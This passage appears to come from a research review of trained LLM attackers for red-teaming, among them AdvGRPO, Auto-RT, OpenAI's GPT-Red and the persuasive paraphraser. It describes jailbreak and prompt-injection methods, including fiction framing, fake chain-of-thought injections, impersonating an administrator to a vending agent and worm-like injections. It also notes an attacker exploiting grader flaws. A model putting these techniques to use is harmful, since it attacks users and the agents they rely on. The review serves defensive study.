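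### Learning to hold a conversation

The attackers described so far write only one prompt. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, by four Microsoft researchers, presents AdvGRPO, which uses GRPO to train an attacker that reads each reply before writing its next message. Training conversations last up to three turns and end early if the attack succeeds. Each turn earns its own reward, so a message that gets the target to comply scores well even if the target refused an earlier one.

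GPT-4.1 serves as both the target and the judge during training. It rates each reply from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the harmful request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d), and these ratings give the attack reward:

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}.$$

An off-topic reply gets no reward, however harmful it is. But a harmless reply can still get 0.5 if the judge considers it detailed and on topic. This would reward some of the false successes that were a problem for AdvPrompter, so the researchers had good reason to use a separate classifier for the final tests.

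A second reward scores the attacker's own message for faithfulness to the request, use of the assigned strategy and fluency. This gives the attacker something to learn from when every attack fails, but when the two rewards are added together, the one for the message can outweigh the more important one for the reply. Suppose one attack scores 0 for the reply and 0.9 for the message, while another scores 0.1 for both. With the paper's weights of 1 for the reply and 0.5 for the message, the attack that achieved nothing gets a total of 0.45, and the other gets 0.15.

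AdvGRPO avoids this by comparing attacks on each reward separately before adding the results. Suppose the group contains two more attacks, one scoring 0 for the reply and 0.1 for the message, and the other scoring 0.1 and 0.9. The reply and message scores then each become −1 or +1. After weighting, the useless attack gets −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and the slightly successful one gets 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so training now favours the slightly successful one.

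The next table compares each attacker with the same model before training, with both given the same instructions. The target is GPT-4.1, and the requests come from HarmBench, a benchmark that the attackers didn't train on.

| Attacker | Turns allowed | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 | 60.0% | 91.0% |
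| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 1 | 0.5% | 71.0% |

The trained 7-billion-parameter model did better with one message than the untrained 14-billion-parameter model did with five. Success rates were about as high on HarmBench as on held-out requests from the training benchmark, AdvBench. But both benchmarks consist of ordinary harmful requests, so the goals changed much less than in garak's move from insults to malware.

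The reasoning model started near zero because it tended to recognise the task as harmful and censor itself. A third reward, for reasoning that stays committed to the attack, overcame this after about ten training steps.

Removing a model's refusals without teaching it to attack worked poorly. The researchers tested a version of Qwen2.5-14B with its safety training removed by another method. It succeeded 25.5% of the time with one turn and 55.0% with five, slightly less often than the unmodified model in the table. They conclude that removing refusals is necessary but not sufficient. For this model, the results show only that it is not sufficient, since the model attacked at least as well with its refusals intact.

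### How far the attacks carry over

The trained 14-billion-parameter attacker also succeeded on 82% to 88.5% of HarmBench requests against three small open models it hadn't trained against. It is unclear how much of this success comes from training, because the paper reports no results for an untrained attacker against these models, which are probably easier to attack than GPT-4.1.

*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) shows that transfer depends heavily on the training target. Its method, TRACE, also trains an attacker to hold conversations. After training against Qwen2.5-7B, a relatively weak target, the attacker averaged 91% on models from the same family but only 42% on others. After training against gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it averaged 80% on the same family and 72% on others. An attacker trained on two families at once reached 90% on a third, but the third was Qwen, so the result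 may be due as much to the easy target as to the training.

An attacker can transfer well to new requests and new targets with very few strategies, if those strategies work on many models. The AdvGRPO attacker came to present almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Adding PISmith's reward for randomness produced somewhat more varied stories, such as documentaries and training courses, but lowered the success rate from 84% to 73%. A second method for keeping the output random had little effect on the success rate or the variety.

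This kind of generality is useful for showing that a model is vulnerable, but less so for finding its other vulnerabilities, and it limits what a defender can learn from the attacker.

### Training the target at the same time

AdvGRPO can also train the target, called the defender. The two models take turns training for ten steps each, starting with the attacker. Half of the defender's requests are harmful, and it earns one minus the attack reward on these. It earns a helpfulness score on the harmless half, so it can't do well by refusing everything. Paulus and colleagues' earlier defence against AdvPrompter had no protection against blanket refusal.

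The researchers begin with an attacker that has already trained against a fixed target, because when both models start from scratch, the defender quickly wins. Deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so the attack reward is almost always near zero and neither model has much to learn from.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. For comparison, the table includes AdvGame, a 2025 method from Paulus et al. that also trains an attacker and a defender together. The first three columns show how often attacks succeeded, and the last two show how often the defender answered harmless requests that look harmful.

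| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless, WildJailbreak | Harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |

The stronger attacker produced a safer defender, but that defender refused 11% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from less than 1% before training. Its scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

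DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that people wrote and shared online, and many of them still worked. The researchers suspect that the attacker's narrow repertoire left the defender unprepared for other styles. The attack benchmarks are all fixed sets of prompts, so they don't show how the finished defender would fare against a new attacker trained to beat it.

The researchers removed three parts of the method in turn and ran each version three times, but the results don't clearly show which parts matter. The full method let through 22% of WildJailbreak attacks on average, compared with 30% when it combined the rewards before normalising them and 32% without the attacker's head start. The standard deviations for those two versions were 15 and 17 percentage points, so three runs are too few to establish either difference. Alternating after every step instead of every ten gave 23%, almost the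 same as the full method.

### Searching for strategies

Another way to avoid overfitting to particular requests is to train the attacker to write general strategies. *Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains one Vicuna-7B model to invent a strategy and uses a second, which stays fixed, to apply it to each harmful request. The method abandons a strategy early if it repeats previous ones or if the rewritten request no longer matches the original. To get more frequent rewards, it also tests each attack on a deliberately weakened copy of the target, much as RL-Hammer uses an easier model. Making that copy normally requires the target's weights, but weakening the target with harmful examples in its prompt also worked.

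Averaged over the paper's 16 main targets, the success rate was 38.4% for Auto-RT, 21.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 21.3% for an untrained model that saw four examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore brought almost no benefit over the untrained model. These rates are for each method's best 100 strategies, chosen by their results on the test requests, so a typical strategy would do worse. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Auto-RT* reports a gain of "up to 16.63%", but that is the average gap between Auto-RT and ordinary reinforcement learning, in percentage points.

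Auto-RT also did worse than the untrained model on R2D2, a target trained to resist attacks, succeeding 12.5% of the time compared with 27.2%. Averaged over all targets, a genetic algorithm that starts from handwritten jailbreaks succeeded 55.2% of the time, compared with 38.4% for Auto-RT. The advantage of training appeared after the researchers defended each target against the first round of attacks. Auto-RT still succeeded 38.2% of the time, while the genetic algorithm fell to 17.9%.

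### Using a more capable model instead

The case against training a small attacker is that a more capable model may attack better without being trained to. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals, then used them as attackers. None of the attackers was trained to attack. Each followed the instructions of four existing methods, including PAIR, and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests.

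Attackers that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, succeeded more often, with a rank correlation above 0.84. More capable targets were harder to break. What mattered most was the gap between the two. If a and t are the scores of the attacker and the target, the study's median curve is

$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = 1.73\,[\text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t)] - 0.79,$$

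where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The best attacker in the study scored about 62%. The curve gives such an attacker a 68% success rate against a target that scores 40%, 31% against an equally capable target, and 9% against one that scores 80%.

Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores suggested, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. The pattern otherwise held for most models, including closed ones that were more capable than every attacker. An attacker that doesn't improve should therefore become less effective with each generation of targets, and replacing it with a better general model should help.

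But Panfilov and colleagues didn't test whether training changes this. They acknowledge that their curve might not hold if training can turn a weak model into a much stronger attacker. They add that existing trained attackers often transfer poorly to newer targets.

In the AdvGRPO results, doubling the size of the untrained attacker from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised its single-turn success rate against GPT-4.1 by 4 percentage points, while training the smaller model raised it by 40.5. With five turns, doubling the size added 23 points and training added 47.5. At least in this range, training helped far more than doubling the size. Capability still mattered after training, since the larger model remained ahead.

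MMLU-Pro is therefore a reasonable predictor of how well an untrained model will attack, but a poor one for a model trained to attack. The AdvGRPO experiments don't refute the curve, because they used different instructions and left out the protective system prompt that Panfilov and colleagues gave their target.

### Reasoning models with instructions

Reasoning models, which work through a problem privately before they answer, are an obvious alternative to a small trained attacker. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave four of them written instructions and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets, covering 70 harmful requests. Three other models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

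The paper reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests drew the top score of 5 at least once. Each request had 360 chances to do so, ten in each of 36 conversations, one for every pair of attacker and target. The rates for individual attackers also count a request as a success if it drew a 5 from any of the nine targets. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3-235B on 13%. Across the seven categories of request, only between 2.3% and 7.9% of replies received a 5.

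The results for individual targets are more informative, though they still combine four attackers. GPT-4o gave at least one reply with the top score for 61% of the requests, and Claude 4 Sonnet for only 3%. When the researchers sent the requests directly, the targets almost never gave such replies. Instructions alone can turn some models into effective attackers, but the 97% figure is a poor guide to how likely a particular attacker is to break a particular target.

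Hagendorff and colleagues argue that the attackers' reasoning is essential. As evidence, they tested DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, and only 4 of the 900 replies it drew got the top harm score. This is a good comparison with DeepSeek-R1 because the two share a base model. But Qwen3-235B does reason, and the replies it drew were less harmful on average (0.55) than those DeepSeek-V3 drew (0.89). Qwen3-235B often revealed its plan to the target, and it sometimes dropped its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. AdvGRPO's training corrected a similar failure in a reasoning model about 1/25 the size.

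Untrained attackers also take human effort. The researchers refined their instructions through extensive testing, and the attackers failed when they received only a brief order to jailbreak the target. Most of the persuasive tactics they used came from the instructions. People therefore do by hand some of what reinforcement learning would otherwise do, and they may have to redo it when the targets change. For example, when the researchers added a fixed safety reminder to every message that reached the targets, DeepSeek-R1 got only 5 top scores from 900 replies. Nobody then revised the attacker's instructions to get around the reminder, so this result doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker that had adapted to it.

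### Equal models and equal budgets

Hagendorff and colleagues didn't compare their attackers with trained ones, and their results can't be compared with AdvGRPO's because the requests, targets and scoring all differ. The most reliable evidence comes from experiments that test the same model before and after training, with the same number of attempts. Padmakumar and colleagues' experiment and AdvGRPO's both do this, and training helped considerably in both.

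Training doesn't always give an attacker an advantage over untrained ones. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains an attacker that makes small edits to a prompt while preserving its meaning. Training generally improved the attacks, but against GPT-5.4-mini the benefit nearly vanished under a judge not used in training. The target's accuracy was 84.4% under attack from the untrained model and 84.0% from the trained one. Under the judge used in training, PAIR reduced the same target's accuracy to 77.6%, while the trained attacker reduced it only to 92.6%. However, PAIR used more queries, and its prompts changed the original meaning much more.

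Even the matched experiments don't count the queries used in training. Padmakumar and colleagues' settings imply about 181,000 attacks for each pass through the data. With that many attacks, someone testing 500 goals could instead give an untrained attacker more than 360 attempts at each, and PAIR shows that repeated attempts with feedback can achieve a lot. Training becomes easier to justify as the number of goals grows, provided the new goals resemble the training goals closely enough for the skill to carry over.

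AutoInject compares trained and untrained attackers under the same query budget, which covers both training and attacking. Updating the attacker's weights nearly doubled its success rate against GPT-5-nano, but against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, the untrained attacker did almost as well as the trained one.

Training therefore seems most valuable when a target resists almost everything an untrained attacker tries. The untrained version of Yin and colleagues' attacker, for example, almost never succeeded against their six new targets. But that attacker has only 4 billion parameters, and a frontier model with good instructions would be a much stronger untrained attacker. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI compared its trained attacker with a prompted GPT-5.5 using the same tools, and the two made similar progress on easy tasks.

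## GPT-Red: an attacker trained by the owner of closed weights

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, whose weights nobody outside OpenAI can download. OpenAI trained it to attack OpenAI's other models, so one company controlled the attacker, its targets and the training code. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI had already trained attackers to write prompt injections in 2024, and a year later the company built one to test its web browser.

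### The Atlas attacker and the target's hidden reasoning

ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user, so any page or email it opens could carry a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a frontier model as an attacker to find injections that work on this agent. OpenAI used end-to-end reinforcement learning, so the attacker learned from whether the whole attack worked, even if the harmful task took the agent dozens of steps.

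While reasoning, the attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise and retest the draft several times before committing to a final version.

Access to the agent's reasoning gives the attacker a large advantage. If the attacker saw only whether each draft worked, it couldn't tell an agent that never noticed the injection from one that almost obeyed it. The reasoning shows which of these happened and often why. OpenAI hides these traces from its customers, so outside attackers have to guess. This access doesn't fit neatly into the usual white-box, gray-box and black-box levels, because the traces are text but ordinary customers never see them.

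In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. The company trained a new version of the browser agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The post shows that the attacker could find serious failures, but not how often, because it reports no success rates.

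### One round of GPT-Red's training

*GPT-Red*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes a much larger version of the same idea. The attacker trains by self-play against a group of target models, called defenders, most of which learn at the same time.

Each round starts with an ordinary task for the defender, such as researching a question on the web. The training system picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to a web address. GPT-Red writes a draft attack in a file, submits it to the defender through a tool, reads the result and edits the file. It can also write code that tests many variants at once. In one example, it worked out a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly dividing up the remaining possibilities.

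The system inserts only the final version of the attack into the defender's task, lets the defender continue from there, and updates both models based on the result.

Every environment has a threat model that defines what the attacker can see and change. GPT-Red can usually see the user's latest message and the text it is about to alter. It can change one tool response or a few unimportant files, but not privileged files such as a user's standing instructions to a coding agent. Code and other language models check each attack, and an attack that breaks these rules gets no reward. Without this check, GPT-Red could learn to succeed by changing things no real adversary could reach.

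GPT-Red often receives the probabilities of the defender's tokens, and sometimes the full record of what the defender did. The paper calls GPT-Red's access to the defender black-box, but access that includes token probabilities is gray-box.

### Why a defender can't win by refusing everything

In the prompt-injection environments, GPT-Red is rewarded if the defender carries out the injected goal. The defender is rewarded only if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an injection, the defender has to ignore the injection and write the summary. If it stops work as soon as it sees anything suspicious, neither model is rewarded.

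The jailbreak environments lack this protection. There, a rubric measures how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, and the defender is trained to keep that score low, which it could do by refusing everything. The rest of the training, which includes many ordinary tasks, presumably discourages this. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *GPT-Red*, reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general capabilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests, but it gives no figures for either.

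The attacker can also exploit mistakes in how the environments are scored. In one environment, the rules forbade Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic check counted as a violation. The paper describes such edge cases as common tricks. Some of the attacker's successes therefore come from problems with the rule or the grader, and a developer would want to separate them from real failures before training on them.

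### What many defenders and more compute added

OpenAI ran smaller experiments to find out which parts of the method mattered. One compared independent attempts with a sequence of attempts in which the attacker could learn from each result, using the same number of queries for both. The sequence succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. The attacker in this experiment had no special training, so the gain came entirely from feedback.

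A second experiment compared defenders trained against different attackers. Defenders became most robust when the attacker was also learning, and less so when it was a fixed model given instructions, even if that model could query the defender. This is the best evidence that training the attacker helps the defender, because successive GPT models also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red.

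Training only the attacker produced a specialist that beat the defender it had practised on but did worse against others. Self-play against a single defender often narrowed the attacker to one class of strategies, the same mode collapse that affected earlier attackers. To prevent this, OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. After an early run against nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each. The researchers judged GPT-Red's attacks to be diverse from reading them, but the paper has no measure of diversity to compare with earlier attackers.

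OpenAI reports stable training without the head start that AdvGRPO's attacker needed, perhaps because both sides began as strong reasoning models.

OpenAI used about as much compute for the full run as it uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent production models. It built the environments by converting tasks it already uses to train those models, so the number of places to attack grows as the models learn to do more. GPT-Red had less practice with images, long conversations and jailbreaks than with written prompt injections.

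All of this requires control over the weights. Publishing them is one way to give a trainer that control, but OpenAI already had it as their owner, so closed weights were no obstacle. It had all the freedoms that open weights give a trainer, including a starting model that doesn't refuse, since some experiments used an internal "helpful-only" model as the attacker. Unlike a university group with open weights, it also had a frontier model to start from, access to its targets' hidden reasoning, and no risk that a provider would ban its account.

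### People, a vending machine and a coding agent

In the best-known result, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in a copy of a public prompt-injection competition. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers who had attacked the same model. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-5.1 also seems to have been a new target, since the paper describes GPT models up to GPT-5.2 as held out. However, GPT-Red had trained against their more robust successors.

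Training accounts for only part of the gap. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without querying the target. It did considerably better when it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still.

It is also unclear what the 13% measures. The announcement describes it as a share of scenarios, but the paper describes the same comparison in terms of average attack success. If the human figure is an average over many people's attempts, it is weak evidence of what people can do as a group. If ten people each had an independent 13% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of them would succeed in about 75% of the scenarios. The researchers also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

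The second test targeted Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of Vendy and a simulation to practise on, then attacked the live agent. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: to cut an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The price attack made a message look as if it came from a trusted administrator. An attack developed in simulation can therefore work on a deployed agent, but the test covered only one agent, and few outsiders would have such a close copy to practise on.

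The third test is a better measure of what training added because it is close to a before-and-after comparison. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, the model it was trained from, each tried to steal data from a Codex coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini. Both had the same tools and the same ten scenarios, could choose which to attack next, and could apply what they learned from one to another. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the hard ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. This fits the earlier evidence that training matters most against resistant targets, although ten scenarios and three runs per attacker are a small sample.

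### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red discovered "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the injected text imitates the target's private reasoning so that the target treats the attacker's instruction as its own conclusion. These attacks worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but they work on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, less than 10% of the time. Being able to read real reasoning probably makes it easier to imitate, but it isn't essential, since outside researchers found the same attack independently.

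GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override instructions from the developer or from OpenAI. Indirect injections, which arrive in emails, web pages and files, are more dangerous for an agent and succeed more often. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded in OpenAI's tests. The indirect figures for GPT-5.6 come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and those for Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last two rows come from the October update *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), as reported by 鲍 (Bao) in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*.

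| Target | Direct injections | Indirect injections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% |

Astra is far more robust than its predecessors. However, GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Luna on indirect injections, although the tests may have changed.

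These rates are averages per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.77% chance of success each time would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts. At Astra's rate, that would take about 330 attempts. The rates for deployed models should be lower, because OpenAI ran its indirect tests without the additional safeguards that deployed models have.

A model can look nearly unbreakable or quite vulnerable depending on the attacker, the setting and the number of attempts. The web article *claude opus prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker called Shade hijacked a computer-using agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on 17.8% of first attempts, and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards on, the rate within 200 attempts fell to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, Shade never succeeded. The software developer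 Simon Willison describes a public challenge in which people sent the same model 6,000 emails without getting it to reveal a secret.

### Attackers the target hasn't met

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks before measuring how well it resisted them. A low failure rate could mean that the model learned to ignore injections in general, or only that it recognises GPT-Red's style. AdvPrompter, for example, regained some of its success when Paulus and colleagues resumed training it against the hardened target.

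OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each type of task, and all of agentic coding. On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. The attacks were deliberately hard, so the results don't predict everyday failure rates, but the failure rates were much higher than one in 2,000. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack from the human competition, apart from one grading error, but those attacks were written for older models and nobody adapted them to the new one.

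Yin and colleagues ran a tougher test. They trained a small open-weights attacker against GPT-5.6 Luna itself, and it hijacked Luna in 66.3% of single attempts, compared with 2.94% in OpenAI's indirect tests. The three GPT-5.6 models also ranked differently. Luna was the most robust in OpenAI's averages, but Yin and colleagues found it the easiest to attack, followed by Terra and then Sol.

The tasks differed, which could explain some of this. GPT-Red is a far more capable model than the small attacker, so general capability can't explain it. Most likely, Luna had learned to resist GPT-Red, and the small attacker had learned to beat Luna. OpenAI's training made Luna harder to attack, since simpler attackers trained directly against it never succeeded, but the training did not make Luna robust to an attacker that could keep adapting.

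For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added tests of this kind for jailbreaks. An attacker that had played no part in Astra's training wrote half of the fixed jailbreak prompts, and separate held-out attackers held multi-turn conversations with the model. Astra did better than earlier models on both. OpenAI also had Gray Swan, an outside company, help test Astra for prompt injection. These results are more informative than the 99.99% against GPT-Red's direct injections, which mainly shows that that test has become too easy.

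### Keeping the attacker inside

OpenAI doesn't plan to release GPT-Red. It says that keeping the model separate from its products prevents adversaries from getting the "malicious capabilities" it trained into GPT-Red. In *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, Constantin (2026) describes the model as working too well to release.

The caution is reasonable because GPT-Red's attacks worked on models it had not trained against, and a new defence protects only the models that receive it. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that GPT-Red later found injections that spread like a computer worm, with simulated agents copying them into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against such attacks, but other companies' agents would not get that protection.

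Adversaries can train their own attacker models even if OpenAI keeps GPT-Red secret. Yin and colleagues needed only a small open model and paid access to their targets. Withholding GPT-Red therefore helps only to the extent that it is stronger than the attackers adversaries can train themselves, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure that difference.

Outside researchers and companies that build agents can't repeat the 84% test, check how the failures were graded, or find out whether GPT-Red would break their own systems. The few attacks printed in the paper illustrate GPT-Red's methods but aren't enough to test a defence against them. OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide instead directs developers to Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool.

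OpenAI can share the benefits of GPT-Red without releasing its weights. In the vending machine test, it kept the attacker in-house, ran it against another company's agent, and disclosed the weaknesses it found. It could do the same for other companies, but they would have to trust OpenAI with details of their systems, and OpenAI would still decide whose systems to test.

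## The persuasive paraphraser: an attacker trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service

University researchers have also trained an attacker on OpenAI's closed weights, long before GPT-Red and on a far smaller scale. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) turned GPT-3.5 into an attacker without access to its weights, by uploading at most 230 examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

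The persuasive paraphraser, the attacker built by Zeng and colleagues, takes a request that a target refuses and rewrites it using a given persuasion technique. They listed 40 techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, ranging from logical appeals and expert endorsements to compliments and threats. Each has a definition and an example of how to use it to persuade someone to quit smoking.

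### Why the rewriting needed training

The researchers first tried prompting GPT-4 to do the rewriting. This worked in some cases, but sometimes GPT-4's safety training led it to change the request's intent. For example, it rewrote a request about ways to hurt oneself as a request for help coping with difficult feelings. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 kept the intent of the same request.

So the main purpose of training was to get a model to do reliably what it could already do some of the time. Zeng and colleagues remark that someone with access to a model without guardrails might need only a prompt. The version they published that August omits this remark from its account of the method, but later work supports it. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes using the released code to have GPT-4 and an open Mixtral model rewrite 200 requests with each of the five most effective techniques, without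 training either model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an uncensored open-weights model as the attacker, so the attacker's refusals couldn't distort the results.

Ordinary chat models still often refuse to write attacks. In the tests for *ATTCK-R* (2026), only the Qwen-3 models wrote attacks for every kind of goal. Llama-3.3-70B produced usable attacks for 16 to 21 of 100 goals, depending on the target.

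### The broad scan

To get their first training examples, Zeng and colleagues found a prompt that made GPT-4 rewrite a single request for instructions to make napalm. They collected three rewrites for each technique, 120 in all, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on them with the service's default settings. The resulting model could rewrite other requests too, and 92.9% of the prompts the researchers checked applied the intended technique correctly.

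They then scanned GPT-3.5 for weaknesses, so the target came from the same model family as the attacker. The scan used 42 harmful requests, three for each of 14 categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. The attacker rewrote each request 20 times with each technique, producing 33,600 prompts.

GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak. This is much stricter than searching for refusal phrases. Other researchers had earlier found that the same kind of judge agreed well with human labels (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

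GPT-3.5 refused all 42 requests in their plain form, but some rewrites in every category succeeded. Logical appeals and endorsements from authorities worked best, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats were less effective. The best technique depended on the request. Logical appeals worked well for unauthorised legal advice but less well for political campaigning, while appeals to negative emotions worked better for campaigning than for legal advice. Blocking one or two techniques therefore wouldn't fix the problem.

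### Retraining on the prompts that worked

For the second stage, the researchers fine-tuned another GPT-3.5 paraphraser on 230 successful prompts from the scan. They balanced the sample across techniques and categories, so this attacker could not learn that some techniques work better than others. It learned what a successful logical appeal or threat looks like, and a separate program chose which technique it used.

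The test used 50 requests from AdvBench. For each request, the program tried one technique after another, each in a new conversation, until the judge gave a reply the top score. One pass through all 40 techniques counted as a trial. The table compares the paraphraser with PAIR and GCG. PAIR sent up to 120 prompts per request, as did the paraphraser over three trials. For the closed models, the GCG results come from suffixes found on open models.

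| Target | Paraphraser, 3 trials | PAIR | GCG | Paraphraser, 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 68% | 30% | 16% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 42% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 54% | 0% | 92% |
| Claude Instant | 0% | 4% | 0% | – |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 4% | 4% | – |

The abstract's figure of "over 92%" refers to the last column, where two of the three rates are exactly 92%. Ten trials allow up to 400 prompts per request, so these rates are close to an ASR@400 and don't measure how often a single prompt works.

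The judge's false alarms could also add up over so many attempts, but it evidently didn't score Claude's refusals as jailbreaks. Each of the two Claude models received 6,000 prompts over three trials, and none of the replies got the top score. The judge could still have scored partly compliant replies too high. One of the GPT-4 successes that the paper prints is a short social media post celebrating a drive after a few drinks, which is irresponsible but doesn't give dangerous information.

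Claude's resistance is hard to explain. All 230 training examples had worked on GPT-3.5, so the attacker might have learned something specific to OpenAI's models, but it also did well against Meta's Llama 2. The other attacks did badly on Claude too. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in safety training may explain the resistance, but they didn't test this.

They also conclude that stronger models may be more vulnerable to persuasion, because GPT-4 was easier to break than GPT-3.5 in the early trials. But after three trials, GPT-4 had been broken on only one more of the 50 requests than GPT-3.5, and after ten trials, GPT-3.5 had been broken on one more than GPT-4. These differences are too small to show a trend, and a much larger study by Panfilov and colleagues found the opposite.

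### The same service as a defence

Zeng and colleagues also used the fine-tuning service to train a defence. They reversed 50 of the attacker's 230 training examples to teach GPT-3.5 to turn a persuasive prompt back into the plain request. They also added 50 harmless instructions so that it wouldn't treat every input as harmful. The target model then receives the plain request instead of the persuasive prompt, and usually refuses it.

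This summariser cut the paraphraser's ten-trial success rate against GPT-4 from 92% to 2%. GPT-4 instructed to summarise prompts, without any fine-tuning, cut it only to 46%. However, the trained summariser had learned from the same pool of prompts as the attacker, and nobody retrained the attacker to get past it. The trained summariser also lowered GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a helpfulness test marked out of 10, from 8.97 to 6.65. A one-sentence instruction not to be easily persuaded lowered the score only to 8.85 but still let 38% of requests through.

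### Imitation without a target in the loop

The persuasive paraphraser shows that people could turn a model into a working attacker without access to its weights. Supervised fine-tuning with default settings was enough, even to overcome the base model's refusals. The method depended on OpenAI's service accepting the training data, which it did at the time.

But the researchers had to find good examples themselves. They got the first 120 by working out by hand how to prompt GPT-4, and selected the next 230 from 33,600 attempts on a live target. *PISmith* sent fewer than half as many queries to its defended target during training. However, these attempts were also meant to map which techniques work, and fewer could have produced 230 successes. The comparison with PAIR doesn't count these queries.

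The attacker also learned nothing from its failures, because the program moved on to the next technique without updating the attacker's weights. Information about the target reached the attacker only once, when the researchers chose which prompts to train on. ADV-LLM and ProAdvPrompter instead repeat a cycle of writing prompts, testing them and fine-tuning the attacker many times. A supervised service could in principle support this with a new training job for each cycle, but reinforcement learning would also use the failures.

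The results show that the whole system worked, including the list of techniques and the 400 attempts. They don't show how much fine-tuning on the 230 examples improved the attacks, because the main comparison is with other methods, not with the same model before fine-tuning.

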